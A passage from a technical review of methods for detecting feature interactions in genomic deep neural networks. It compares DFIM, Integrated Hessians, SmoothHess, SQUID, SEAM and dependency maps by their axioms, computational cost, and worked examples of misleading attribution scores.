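a rounded version that approaches ReLU as $\beta$ increases (this $\beta$ has nothing to do with the one in the integral). The creases become narrow curved bands, which the integral can pick up. The network doesn't need retraining, and a smoother network also needs fewer points to approximate the integral. They found that fewer than 300 points were generally enough. DFIM can skip this step because it compares attributions before and after a sizeable change to the input, which can carry the input across a crease.

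SoftPlus has critics. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothHess*, object that it rounds every internal unit, which makes the effect on the output uneven and hard to control. They blur the network's output instead. Their method adds random noise to the input many times and computes the gradient each time. If the gradient for feature $j$ tends to be higher when the noise has increased feature $i$, the two features interact. With noise $\delta_k$ of variance $\sigma^2$, the estimate from $n$ samples is

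$$H \approx \frac{1}{n\sigma^2}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\delta_k\,\nabla f(x+\delta_k)^{T}.$$

The SmoothHess paper compared SmoothHess with SoftPlus smoothing on a network that had memorised the function $Kx_1x_2$, where $K$ was 5, 3, 12 or −10 depending on the quadrant. At the centre, where the quadrants meet, a method that treats all directions equally should return the average $K$, 2.5. SmoothHess did so at all but the lowest noise levels, while SoftPlus almost never did. This is a good test of whether a method smooths evenly, but it doesn't show which method would find more real interactions in a DNA network.

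### How Integrated Hessians performed in tests

Janizek and colleagues compared their method with four others, but not with DFIM. The four were the Shapley interaction index; the plain second derivative at the input; Neural Interaction Detection, which infers interactions from the weights of a network's first layer; and Contextual Decomposition, which tracks the contribution of a chosen group of features through the layers.

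They first timed each method on scoring all the feature pairs in 1,000 samples, using five-layer networks with 5, 50 and 500 input features. Integrated Hessians was slower than the existing methods when there were few features but scaled better. Apart from the plain second derivative, the existing methods need a number of separate runs that grows with the square of the number of features, whereas a graphics processor can compute many second derivatives in parallel. Even with only 200 samples per estimate, the Shapley interaction index could not finish the 500-feature case, which would have taken an estimated 1,000 hours.

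To test accuracy, they adapted a benchmark called Remove and Retrain. They drew ten features at random and made each label a weighted sum of 20 interactions between pairs. They trained a network to predict the labels almost perfectly, then used each method to rank the interactions by size. Starting from the top of each ranking, they corrupted one interaction at a time by multiplying its term in the label by random noise, and retrained the network. A good ranking puts the largest interactions first, so the error should rise quickly.

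They repeated this for five kinds of interaction: the product, maximum and minimum of two features, and the hyperbolic tangent and cosine of their sum. In the main text, they report that Integrated Hessians beat every existing method on all five, but according to the appendix, the sampled Shapley interaction index did just as well. It is fairer to conclude that Integrated Hessians matched the best existing method with much less computation.

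A smaller experiment gives a better idea of absolute accuracy. With five features and all ten pairs interacting, they measured the rank correlation between each method's scores and the true interactions in individual inputs, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Method | Products | Minimum or maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 0.991 | 0.313 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.992 | 0.271 |
| Second derivative at the input | 0.008 | −0.086 |
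| Contextual Decomposition | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The two methods with the strongest theoretical backing score almost perfectly on products but poorly on minimum and maximum. The low scores may be partly due to the scoring standard, which counts all of $\max(x_1,x_2)$ as interaction even though some of it is the separate effect of each feature. Still, a method can satisfy many axioms and, by a reasonable standard, rank the interactions in a particular input badly.

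### Does DFIM need discrete inputs?

Janizek and colleagues left DFIM out because their simulated features were continuous, and they argue that DFIM works only when each feature has a small number of possible values, as in DNA.

This is true of the single-base version, which tries all three alternative bases at each position. A continuous feature such as blood pressure has too many possible values to try them all. But measuring how attributions change only requires a rule for altering the source feature. Greenside and colleagues used such a rule for motifs, which they replaced with background frequencies. Researchers who compute Shapley interactions for images do much the same when they mask a patch with an average value. Lundberg and colleagues' shortcut, which compares attributions with a feature present and absent, works on ordinary tables of numbers.

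SmoothHess uses attribution changes on fully continuous data. Torop and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts lung function from recordings of people breathing out, including some interrupted by coughing. In one recording with an early cough, the first half-second interacted most strongly with the plateau the cough caused. So the objection applies to DFIM as published but not to the general approach, and it hardly matters for DNA.

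Integrated Hessians has the advantage that the same formula works on many kinds of data. Janizek and colleagues used it to compare how two networks classified the sentence "this movie was not bad". A large language model classified it as positive and had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A simpler network classified it as negative and had mostly negative interactions, including the one between "movie" and "bad".

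They also trained a network on 12,362 measurements of how leukaemia patients' cells responded to pairs of drugs. The attributions identified venetoclax as the most important drug, but its contribution varied between samples. Integrated Hessians traced some of this variation to a negative interaction with the drug artemisinin, and external data confirmed this interaction.

### Which axioms should a score satisfy?

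Janizek and colleagues also object that most earlier scores break the axioms. They say that DFIM lacks completeness, and that whether it satisfies several other axioms depends on the attribution method it uses. A full DFIM table doesn't sum to $f(x)-f(r)$, so we can't read a score as a share of the output.

It does have a more limited kind of completeness, though. DeepLIFT's attributions sum to $f(x)-f(r)$ before the mutation and to $f(x^{s\to\gamma})-f(r)$ after it. If the reference stays the same, the scores for one mutation must therefore sum to

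$$f(x) - f(x^{s\to\gamma}),$$

as long as we include the change in the source's own attribution. This is the mutation's total effect on the output, so each score is a share of something we can measure. The property disappears once we keep only the largest score from the three possible mutations.

More fundamentally, researchers disagree about the axioms. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) points out that no method satisfies all the axioms in the literature, and proves that a few modest ones lead to a unique answer if we score groups of every size. For a pair, that answer is the second difference with all other features at the reference. But ten features have 1,024 possible groups, so in practice people stop at pairs and then have to decide what to do with interactions among three or more features. The Shapley-Taylor index, another extension of the Shapley value,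 divides a three-way interaction among the three pairs. Integrated Hessians also gives some of it to the single features.

Integrated Hessians counts part of an interaction as main effects even when there are only two features. For $f = x_1x_2$, with both inputs at 1 and a reference of zero, the output depends entirely on the interaction, since either feature alone gives an output of zero. The method puts 0.25 in each of the table's four cells, so half of the output appears as main effects. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn propose a correction that scores single features and pairs directly from the outputs and uses Integrated Hessians only for what remains. They conclude that researchers must choose axioms to suit their goals. A score that mixes interactions with main effects is a poor choice for finding pairs of motifs that depend on each other, even if it satisfies completeness.

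*H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026), a method for images, uses second derivatives only to find groups of pixels that interact. It starts from an important pixel, adds pixels whose second derivative with that pixel is above a threshold, and repeats until the group is full. Mehrotra and colleagues found SoftPlus noisy and smoothed the network with a different function. The method then scores each group with a separate formula based on gradients between a reference and the image.

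One of their nine axioms is that scores can never be negative, which rules out the score Integrated Hessians gives for XOR. Another is linearity, which requires a score to change sign when the network's output does. Only a score that is always zero could satisfy both. Their formula takes absolute values, so it is never negative but isn't linear.

H-Sets nevertheless beat five other methods on all four networks and both sets of photographs in the main test, which removed the most important pixels and measured how much the network's accuracy fell. But in a supplementary test on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, plain DeepLIFT scored higher on two of the four networks, 0.43 against 0.34 on one and 0.43 against 0.38 on the other. H-Sets also took 16 to 46 seconds per ImageNet image, while Integrated Gradients took less than 0.3 seconds.

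## The case for many mutations: output experiments, surrogate models and clustered maps

Axioms specify how to divide a network's output on a given input, but they don't establish whether the network's behaviour near that input is a fluke. A feature interaction score depends on two sequences, the original and one mutant, and a trained network can respond erratically to small changes. Some researchers therefore want to test many mutations, or the same mutation in many sequences, before concluding that two features interact.

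Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues (2024) give some evidence that the erratic behaviour is real in *Interpreting cis-regulatory mechanisms from genomic deep neural networks using surrogate models*. They trained a network to recognise DNA that the human factor GABPA binds. They saved one copy when it performed best on held-out sequences and another after 200 more rounds of training, by which time it had overfitted the training data. They made attribution maps of the same 100 sequences with both copies. Maps from gradients and from DeepSHAP changed much more between the two copies than maps from their own method, which combines the effects of many mutations.

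This is a problem for DFIM because errors specific to one of its two maps remain in the score, and only errors shared by both cancel out. Greenside and colleagues averaged scores over collections of sequences, which helps, but that isn't an option for someone studying a single sequence.

### Measuring the output in many backgrounds

We can also experiment on the network's predictions directly, without using attributions. As Nagai and colleagues explain, removing a motif tests whether the prediction depends on it, and inserting it into random DNA tests whether it is enough by itself. To test whether two motifs interact, we can alter them separately and together, then compute the second difference.

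The surrounding DNA can distort this test. If a random sequence happens to contain a copy of the motif already, for example, inserting another may do very little. Koo, Majdandzic and colleagues (2021), in *Global importance analysis*, also point out that explanations of single sequences vary so much that it is hard to find general trends in them. Their solution is to insert the same pattern into many background sequences and average the effect. With $N$ backgrounds $b_1,\dots,b_N$, the global importance of motif $A$ is

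$$I(A) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[f(b_n + A) - f(b_n)\big],$$

where $b_n + A$ is the background with the motif inserted. For a pair of motifs, we average the second difference in the same way:

$$I(A,B) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[f(b_n+A+B) - f(b_n+A) - f(b_n+B) + f(b_n)\big].$$

*TSPTFBS 2.0*, a study of transcription factors in plants, applies this method to single motifs. The researchers inserted the best match to a motif at five positions, 100 bases apart, in 1,000 sequences from the negative class. They averaged the predicted binding probability over the five positions, subtracted the prediction for the unaltered sequence, and then averaged over all 1,000 sequences. Probabilities are reasonable for ranking single motifs, but logits would again be safer for pairs.

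Testing one pair in 1,000 backgrounds takes 4,000 forward runs, or about 0.4 seconds on the small 1,000-base network timed earlier. Testing all 45 pairs of ten motifs at 33 distances would take only about nine minutes. This measures the interaction directly, so we don't have to assume that a changed attribution means a changed effect.

One drawback of global importance analysis is that we must decide beforehand what to test. *Deep mendelian randomization* describes it as a way to test fairly narrow hypotheses about specific features, using synthetic sequences instead of observed ones. Averaging over backgrounds can also hide an interaction. If two motifs cooperate in half the backgrounds and are redundant in the rest, the average interaction may be close to zero. And many networks are trained only on genomic DNA, so we may learn little about the genome from how they respond to random DNA.

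The features can also be whole regulatory elements instead of motifs. *Interpreting cis-regulatory interactions from large-scale deep neural networks* (2024) introduced CREME, a toolkit for altering these elements. The study applied it to Enformer, a network that reads 393,216 bases, to find elements that raise or lower gene expression and to study how they interact. Mapping interactions between every pair of bases would be impractical for such a long input, but experimenting on a few large elements is manageable.

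### SQUID: fitting a simple model to the network

SQUID, the method that Seitz and colleagues compared with gradients and DeepSHAP, finds interactions within a sequence without needing a list of motifs to test. It copies laboratory experiments in which biologists make thousands of variants of a sequence, measure each one, and fit a model to the results, but it uses the network's predictions in place of the measurements. The fitted model is called a surrogate because it stands in for the network for sequences similar to the original, and we can read its parameters.

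The usual library has 100,000 variants, and each base has a 10% chance of being mutated. These random mutations produce all the combinations we need to test a pair of motifs. A seven-letter motif stays intact in about 48% of the variants ($0.9^7$). With two such motifs, about 23,000 variants keep both intact, 25,000 keep only the first, 25,000 keep only the second, and 27,000 have mutations in both. Each group also contains many different mutations elsewhere in the sequence, so a quirk of one background has little influence.

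The surrogate first calculates a hidden quantity $\phi$ from the sequence:

$$\phi(x) = \theta_0 + \sum_{l}\sum_{c}\theta_{l:c}\,x_{l:c} + \sum_{l<l'}\sum_{c,c'}\theta_{l:c,\,l':c'}\,x_{l:c}\,x_{l':c'}.$$

Here $x_{l:c}$ is 1 if position $l$ has base $c$ and 0 otherwise. The first sum contains the separate effects of the bases, and the second contains an interaction term for every pair. A fitted curve $g$ then converts $\phi$ into the predicted output, $\hat y = g(\phi)$. A final component describes how widely the network's outputs scatter around this prediction.

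Before we can interpret the pairwise terms, we need a rule for separating pairwise effects from single-base effects. Choosing one is called gauge fixing. Without it, the terms have no definite size, because every position has exactly one base and so we can add a constant to some pairwise terms and subtract it from a single-base term without changing any prediction. Seitz and colleagues fixed the gauge before they compared interactions.

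### What the curve does to the interactions

The surrogate model includes the curve $g$ because networks often respond nonlinearly to the total strength of a sequence. Suppose a sequence has three identical sites, and the output is 10 with all three intact, 3 with two, 1 with one and 0 with none. Breaking the first site lowers the output by 7, but breaking a second lowers it by only 2 more. With the third site intact, the second difference for any pair is 10 − 3 − 3 + 1 = 5, so every pair appears to cooperate. But we can describe the same outputs without any pairwise terms if $\phi$ counts the intact sites and $g$ rises steeply at high counts.

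Seitz and colleagues found something similar in a human sequence with three putative AP-1 sites, using a network that predicts accessibility. A surrogate without the curve gave positive interactions of about the same size for every pair of sites. With the curve, some pairs had positive interactions and others negative ones. They concluded that the pairwise terms in the simpler surrogate had been approximating a general nonlinearity.

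I would not call the first set of interactions false, though, because breaking the second site does change the network's output less than breaking the first.

One surrogate attributes this to the particular pair, and the other to a rule that applies to the whole sequence. A plain second difference attributes it to the pair, as does DFIM if it explains the same output.

The curve can also absorb too much of the interaction between features. With only two equally strong features, a suitable curve could reproduce any of the interactions in the table near the start of this report, and the pairwise term would be zero. Fitting the whole library limits this freedom, but a pairwise term of zero still means only that two effects add on the surrogate's fitted scale, not necessarily in the network's output.

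There is good evidence that the curve improves the fit. In one sequence with an AP-1 site, the squared correlation between the surrogate's predictions and the network's rose from 0.58 to 0.86 when Seitz and colleagues added the curve to the surrogate. They also compared single-base scores with laboratory measurements of mutations in 15 disease-associated sequences. With Enformer, SQUID's scores had an average correlation of 0.48 with the measurements, compared with 0.45 for ISM's, and SQUID had a similar advantage with two other networks. These gains over ISM are modest, but they suggest that some of a network's response to a single mutation is noise that a surrogate can smooth away.

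### Pairs of AP-1 sites, and the spacing of Nanog and Sox2

To look for a general pattern, Seitz and colleagues fitted surrogates to 50 genomic sequences with two AP-1 sites 4 to 20 bases apart, then aligned and averaged the pairwise terms. Mutations within the same site interacted positively. One important mutation is enough to stop AP-1 binding, so a second does no further damage. Mutations in different sites interacted negatively. Losing both sites lowers the output more than the two separate losses combined, which suggests that the sites are partly redundant.

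They then combined SQUID with the random backgrounds of global importance analysis. They inserted partly mutated sites for Nanog and Sox2, two factors active in mouse stem cells, a fixed distance apart in random DNA. They then fitted a pairwise surrogate to the predictions of BPNet, a network trained on the binding of these factors. The two sites again interacted negatively. When they repeated the analysis with gaps of 0 to 32 bases, the strength of the interaction rose and fell about every 10.5 bases, the length of one turn of the DNA double helix.

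The periodic pattern could mean that the proteins interact when they sit on the same side of the helix, but part of it may come from the letters of the Sox2 site acting as flanking DNA for Nanog. The network's output is also higher when A and T occur at regular intervals around a Nanog site, and the interaction was weakest where the two central A's of the Sox2 site fell on those positions. The analysis shows that spacing affects the network's predictions, which would be hard to learn from a DFIM of one sequence, where the distance between two motifs never changes.

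### SEAM: sorting 100,000 attribution maps

SQUID summarises many mutations by fitting a model to the outputs. Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues presented SEAM in the October 2025 preprint *Uncovering the Mechanistic Landscape of Regulatory DNA with Deep Learning*. Like DFIM, SEAM tracks how attributions change, but it compares the maps of a whole library of mutants rather than comparing the original map with one mutant's map.

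It usually starts with the same kind of library as SQUID (100,000 variants with a 10% mutation rate) and computes an attribution map for each variant. It then groups similar maps into clusters. In the standard version, every map starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two clusters that least increase the variation within clusters when combined. Averaging the maps in each final cluster reduces the noise and shows which motifs are active in that cluster.

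The next step is to find out which mutations put a variant in one cluster and not another. SEAM makes a table with a row for each cluster and a column for each position, and fills it with the entropy of the bases found there:

$$H = -\sum_{b\in\{A,C,G,T\}} p_b\log_2 p_b,$$

where $p_b$ is the share of the cluster's variants that have base $b$ at that position. At a 10% mutation rate, a position that has no influence on the clustering has an entropy of about 0.63 bits. An entropy near zero means that almost every variant in the cluster kept the same base, so that base is probably essential to the pattern. An entropy well above 0.63 means that mutations there are unusually common, as we would expect if the cluster consists of variants with a broken motif. Another version of the table records the percentage of variants that differ from the original sequence, which makes it easy to spot a mutation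 shared by the whole cluster.

Positions in the same motif tend to gain and lose entropy together across clusters, so SEAM can use this to find the boundaries of motifs. It then labels each cluster by which motifs are intact. If $y_{AB}$ is the median prediction for the cluster with both motifs, $y_A$ and $y_B$ are the medians with only one, and $y_\varnothing$ is the median with neither, the epistasis between them is the second difference of these medians:

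$$I_{AB} = y_{AB} - y_A - y_B + y_\varnothing.$$

SEAM therefore uses attributions to sort the variants but measures the interaction from the network's output. The formula also extends to three motifs:

$$I_{ABC} = y_{ABC} - (y_{AB}+y_{AC}+y_{BC}) + (y_A+y_B+y_C) - y_\varnothing.$$

This is still less clean than a direct experiment. DeepSHAP's attributions add up to the output difference from the reference, so grouping similar maps also tends to group similar outputs. Two clusters may then differ in output for reasons other than the motif that labels them. The formula also has no fitted curve to account for a general nonlinearity, which can therefore look like an interaction between particular motifs. Someone who already knows where the motifs are could skip the attribution maps and sort the variants by whether the motifs' letters are intact.

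SEAM is more useful when we don't know what to look for. In one human promoter, two mutations had little effect separately, but together they created a new motif and reversed the predicted direction of transcription. DFIM would probably miss this, because it makes one mutation at a time and neither mutation changed the map much on its own. But Seitz and colleagues acknowledge that SEAM inherits the additivity assumption of the attribution maps it sorts, and can overlook more complex dependencies.

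### Dependency maps from language models

The methods described so far explain networks that predict a laboratory measurement. A genomic language model instead learns to predict the bases of a genome from the surrounding sequence. Tomaz da Silva, Karollus and colleagues (2025) look for interactions in such models by mutating one position and recording how the predictions at the other positions change (*Nucleotide dependency analysis of genomic language models detects functional elements*).

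The procedure is close to DFIM, with the model's predicted probabilities in place of attributions. For a source $s$ and a target $t$, they try all three mutations $\gamma$ at the source and all four bases $b$ at the target, and keep the largest change in the log-odds:

$$D(t\mid s) = \max_{\gamma,\,b}\left|\log\frac{\text{odds}(b \text{ at } t \mid x^{s\to\gamma})}{\text{odds}(b \text{ at } t \mid x)}\right|.$$

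The odds of a base are its probability divided by the total probability of the other bases. If a mutation lowers the probability of an A from 0.9 to 0.1, its odds fall from 9 to 1/9. This is an 81-fold drop, which lowers the natural log of the odds by 4.4.

If there are only two possible bases at each position, and the model's predictions all come from one consistent probability distribution over sequences, the change in log-odds is exactly the second difference of the log-probability of the whole sequence. A dependency map therefore measures interactions in how likely a sequence is to occur in a genome, not in how the sequence affects binding or accessibility.

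Some of these interactions reflect real biology. In a yeast transfer RNA, which folds into a well-known shape, the map showed which bases pair with each other. Tomaz da Silva and colleagues predicted the base pairs of 172 yeast transfer RNAs almost perfectly by taking the larger of the two directional scores for each pair. They also found four previously unreported RNA structures in *E. coli* that agreed with their laboratory measurements. In regulatory DNA, motifs appeared as dense blocks because their bases all depended on each other. In a fruit fly promoter, the map linked two separate elements that help start transcription.

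Other dependencies have less to do with function. When a sequence contained two copies of the same stretch, the model used each copy to predict the other, which produced a strong line on the map. The maps also depend on the model's design and training data. Models that read DNA in chunks of six letters produced artificial six-by-six blocks, and models trained only on human DNA did not meaningfully learn the structure of human transfer RNAs.

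Researchers had already used similar methods on protein language models to find amino acids that touch in the folded protein. The categorical Jacobian, for example, substitutes every amino acid at every position and records the change in the model's scores for every amino acid at all other positions. A Jacobian normally contains first derivatives, but here each entry comes from an actual substitution. The approach may suit proteins better than regulatory DNA because, as Nagai and colleagues explain, evolution quite tightly constrains which amino acids can occur together, whereas many different DNA sequences can produce the same regulatory activity. Language models trained on whole genomes also often learn less about human regulatory regions than networks trained on assays. However, *Predicting genome-wide functional constraints with GPN-Star* reports meaningful dependencies in binding sites,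 coding regions and splice sites with a newer model, so this limitation may not be permanent.

### When the extra computation is worth it

We can compare the methods by using the speeds from the earlier timings, which were for a small network and 1,000-base sequences:

| Method | Runs or maps | Time for the network alone |
|---|---|---|
| DFIM, every base | 3,001 maps | 1 second with gradients, 53 seconds with DeepSHAP |
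| Output experiment, one motif pair in 1,000 backgrounds | 4,000 runs | 0.4 seconds |
| SQUID | 100,000 runs | 9 seconds |
| SEAM | 100,000 maps | 40 seconds with gradients, 29 minutes with DeepSHAP |

The DeepSHAP times assume ten references. SEAM's standard setting is 100, which would raise its time to about five hours. A dependency map of 1,000 bases also needs 3,001 runs if the language model predicts every position at once, but these models differ too much in size to compare their times fairly.

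SQUID requires fitting a surrogate model as well as running the network. A demonstration in the *squid nn* repository takes about four minutes on one graphics processor, using a network that reads 249 bases. Pairwise surrogates are harder to fit because the number of terms grows with the square of the length. A region of 100 bases has 4,950 pairs of positions, each with 16 combinations of bases, for a total of 79,200 pairwise terms. Seitz and colleagues had computational difficulties with regions longer than about 100 bases, so SQUID can't replace a single-base DFIM of a long sequence.

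SEAM must compute its maps and also compare them with each other, and 100,000 maps make about 5 billion pairs. The *SEAM* package's documentation gives run times of roughly three to nine minutes for libraries of 30,000 to 100,000 variants of the same 249-base input, with attribution methods faster than DeepSHAP.

Spending a few minutes on one disease-associated sequence is worthwhile, because a misleading interaction could waste months in the laboratory. But at four minutes each, a million sequences would take almost eight years on one processor, compared with about two weeks for DFIM with gradients. It is probably best to search a large collection with DFIM, then test the strongest candidates with output experiments or SQUID. This would catch many false positives, but it can't recover interactions that DFIM missed.

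## Does a changed attribution show an interaction?

DFIM can report an interaction that isn't there, or miss a real one, even if its attributions contain no noise. This is easiest to see in small networks, where we can calculate every attribution by hand and compare the score with the second difference. In the examples below, a feature is 1 when it is present and 0 when it is absent, the reference is always 0, and we alter a source by setting it to 0.

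### When the score equals the interaction

Suppose we use ISM as the attribution method. While the source is present, the target's attribution is f(both) − f(source only). Once we remove the source, it is f(target only) − f(neither). The feature interaction score is the first of these minus the second:

$$f(\text{both}) - f(\text{source only}) - f(\text{target only}) + f(\text{neither}).$$

This is exactly the second difference. It stays the same if we swap the source and the target, so the score has no direction. The intuition behind DFIM is therefore sound for at least one attribution method.

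With DNA, we also have to use the same replacement base at the target before and after we alter the source. Greenside and colleagues define a base's ISM score as the largest change from any of its three mutations, and altering the source can change which mutation has the largest effect. If the three mutations lower the output by 3, 1 and 0 before we alter the source, and by 0, 1 and 2 afterwards, the ISM score falls from 3 to 2. The interaction score is therefore 1, but the second differences for the three mutations are 3, 0 and −2.

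An ISM-based map is no faster than pairwise ISM, because it requires the same model runs. Methods that use backpropagation are faster, but the score can then differ from the second difference.

### Two networks with known interactions

The first network requires both features:

$$f(x_1,x_2) = 2\,\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1.5).$$

Its output is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise, so the second difference is 1. In the second network, either feature is enough:

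$$f(x_1,x_2) = 1-\text{ReLU}(1-2x_1-2x_2).$$

Its output is 0 when neither feature is present and 1 otherwise, so the second difference is −1. The table gives the target's attribution with and without the source, followed by the score. Swapping the source and target gives the same results.

| Attribution method | Both necessary: with → without | Score | Either enough: with → without | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
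| ISM | 1 → 0 | 1 | 0 → 1 | −1 |
| Gradient times input | 2 → 0 | 2 | 0 → 0 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | 0.5 → 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 → 1 | −0.5 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 → 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 → 1 | −0.5 |

DeepLIFT's basic rule, which Shrikumar and colleagues call Rescale, uses the slope between a unit's reference state and its current one. In the first network, the ReLU's total input goes from −1.5 to 0.5 and its activation from 0 to 0.5, so the slope is 0.25. Each feature adds 1 to the total input, and the network doubles the ReLU's activation, so each feature gets an attribution of 1 × 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. Without the source, the ReLU stays at 0 and the target gets 0.

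In the second network, when both features are present, the total falls from 1 to −3 and the activation falls from 1 to 0, so the slope is again 0.25 and each feature gets 0.5. When only the target is present, the total falls from 1 to −1, so the slope is 0.5 and the target gets the full output of 1.

With DeepLIFT and Shapley values, the score has the right sign in both networks but is half the second difference, because these methods divide the interaction between the two features and the score includes only the target's share. A DeepLIFT score of 0.5 and an ISM-based score of 1 can therefore describe the same interaction, so we shouldn't compare score sizes across attribution methods.

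The size of a gradient-based score can be almost arbitrary. If we replace the first network with 10·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.9), the outputs for the four inputs don't change, but the gradient-based score rises from 2 to 10, while the DeepLIFT score stays at 0.5. Gradients depend on how steep the function is at the input, and networks that make identical predictions for every real sequence can differ a lot in steepness.

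Gradients also miss the redundancy in the second network, because its output is flat whether one or both features are present. If we follow the advice to compute maps with more than one attribution method, and a negative score appears with DeepLIFT but not with gradients, the two motifs may well be redundant. We shouldn't discard the score just because the methods disagree.

### Adding the scores from both directions

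For two features, we can recover the whole second difference by adding the scores from the two directions. When the source is at its reference, the target is the only feature that differs from the reference, so a method whose attributions sum to the output difference must give the target all of f(target only) − f(neither). The same is true with the roles swapped. When both features are present, their attributions sum to f(both) − f(neither). Subtracting gives

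$$\text{FIS}(t\mid s)+\text{FIS}(s\mid t) = f(\text{both}) - f(\text{source only}) - f(\text{target only}) + f(\text{neither}).$$

This works for DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, but not for gradient times input, which gives 2 + 2 = 4 in the first network. If the sequence contains other features, some of the change can be attributed to them, so the sum is only an estimate.

The identity also explains the scores for the earlier network that outputs the smaller of its two inputs. With inputs of 2 and 1, Rescale gave scores of 1 and 0, which sum to the correct second difference of 1. The uneven split follows from writing the smaller input as $x_1 - \text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$. The sum entering the ReLU goes from 0 to 1, with +2 from the first input and −1 from the second. The slope is 1, so the first input gets an attribution of 2 − 2 = 0 and the second gets 1.

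DeepLIFT's refined rule, RevealCancel, separates the positive part of the change in the total, $\Delta z^+$, from the negative part, $\Delta z^-$. For a unit with activation function $g$ and reference total $z_0$, the positive part is responsible for

$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac12\big[g(z_0+\Delta z^+)-g(z_0)\big]+\tfrac12\big[g(z_0+\Delta z^++\Delta z^-)-g(z_0+\Delta z^-)\big].$$

This is the average effect of adding the positive part before and after the negative part, which is the Shapley value for two players. The formula for $\Delta y^-$ swaps the signs. In the example, the positive part accounts for 1.5 and the negative part for −0.5. The first input gets 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and the second gets 0.5, the same equal split as before. RevealCancel gives the same results as Rescale for the two networks in the table because both features change the total in the same direction.

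Choosing between the rules is partly a matter of taste. Integrated Gradients also gives all the credit to the smaller input, and *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced the method, calls a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". But an attribution of zero is a problem for DFIM, because a target that has no credit both before and after we remove the source gets a score of zero. In a simulation with GATA1 and TAL1 motifs, Shrikumar and colleagues found that Rescale occasionally gave TAL1 no credit for the task that required both. They fixed this by using RevealCancel in the network's fully connected layer, but kept Rescale for the convolutional layers, where RevealCancel added noise.

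### False interactions from exact attributions

Two features can add perfectly and still get nonzero scores. Consider the network

$$f = x_1+x_2+6\,\text{ReLU}(2x_1+x_2-2.5)-6\,\text{ReLU}(x_1+2x_2-2.5).$$

Its outputs are 0 with neither feature, 1 with either one alone and 2 with both. When both are present, each ReLU has an activation of 0.5, and the last two terms cancel. But Rescale divides these two terms differently between the features. The first feature contributes two thirds of the change in the first ReLU's total, while it contributes one third of the change in the second's. As a result, the first feature gets an attribution of 2 and the second gets 0. Each has an attribution of 1 when it is alone, so the scores are +1 and −1.

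RevealCancel and Integrated Gradients give the same false scores, and gradient times input gives +6 and −6. ISM and Shapley values correctly give 0. The function does contain an interaction for inputs between 0 and 1, which Integrated Gradients passes through on its way from the reference, but those inputs don't occur in real sequences, where a base is either present or absent.

I chose the weights to make the problem obvious. Smaller errors of this kind seem likely in a trained network, because it has many internal units whose contributions partly cancel. Adding the values from the two directions helps here too, because +1 and −1 sum to 0. Opposite signs in the two directions are a good reason to check the pair with pairwise ISM.

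DeepLIFT can also give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. For example, ReLU(3x₁ − x₂ − 1) and ReLU(ReLU(3x₁ − 1) − x₂) agree for all nonnegative inputs. Both output 2 when only the first feature is present, 1 when both are present, and 0 otherwise, so the second feature acts as a repressor. With DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, the first network's score is −0.5 whichever feature is removed. The second network's score is −1 when the first feature is removed and 0 when the second is removed. This asymmetry comes entirely from how the second network is wired.

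Sundararajan and colleagues say an attribution method should satisfy implementation invariance, which means it gives identical attributions to networks with identical outputs. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that SHAP satisfies this axiom and DeepLIFT doesn't. Janizek and colleagues warn that if a method violates the axiom, its interaction scores may reflect unimportant details of the network's structure. RevealCancel fixes this example by giving scores of −0.5 in all four cases, but it doesn't satisfy the axiom in general.

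Other methods besides DFIM also report false interactions. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found in *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models* that many interaction scores are higher for pairs of features that are important separately, even if they don't interact. Their method, Diamond, predicts each pair's score from the importance of its two features and keeps only the part that this prediction can't explain. It also trains the network with dummy copies of the features, which are unrelated to the outcome, to estimate how many of the remaining interactions are false. They didn't test DFIM, but the same check would make sense there, since a strong motif's attribution can change more than a weak one's.

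### What the scores in one row add up to

If attributions sum to the output difference, the scores for one mutation, including the change in the source's own attribution, sum to the mutation's total effect on the output. In the network that requires both features, removing the source lowers the output by 1. With DeepLIFT, the source's and target's attributions each fall by 0.5, for a total of 1. With gradient times input, each falls by 2, and the total of 4 is unrelated to the mutation's effect.

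*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients preserve the same total but distribute it differently. The total is therefore more trustworthy than any single score in the row. In our false interaction, removing the first feature lowers its own attribution by 2 and raises the other's by 1, so the row correctly sums to 1 although both entries are misleading.

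There is a useful consequence if we erase the source by setting it to its reference. Its own attribution then falls to zero, so its entry in the row is simply its original attribution, $C_s(x)$. Writing $x^{-s}$ for the input without the source, we get

$$\sum_{t\neq s}\text{FIS}(t\mid s) = \big[f(x)-f(x^{-s})\big]-C_s(x).$$

The scores of the other features add up to the source's ISM effect minus its attribution. Suppose erasing a motif lowers the logit by 3, and DeepLIFT had given the motif an attribution of 2. The other features must then have lost a total of 1 of attribution, and a nearby motif with a score of 0.8 accounts for most of that loss.

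This lets us look for sources that might be worth mapping, and it takes little compute. For ten motifs, we need one attribution map and 11 ordinary runs of the network, instead of 11 attribution maps. A large gap between a motif's ISM effect and its attribution suggests that the motif interacts with something. A gap of zero is less informative, because positive and negative scores can cancel out.

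### Does the score approximate SHAP interactions?

Greenside and colleagues describe their score as "essentially an efficient approximation of SHAP interaction scores". For two features, the two scores are equal if the attributions are Shapley values. Both are 0.5 for the first network in the table and −0.5 for the second. DeepLIFT with Rescale also gives these values for the two networks, but it doesn't match SHAP when the function is the smaller of two inputs. It then gives 1 in one direction and 0 in the other, while SHAP gives 0.5 in both.

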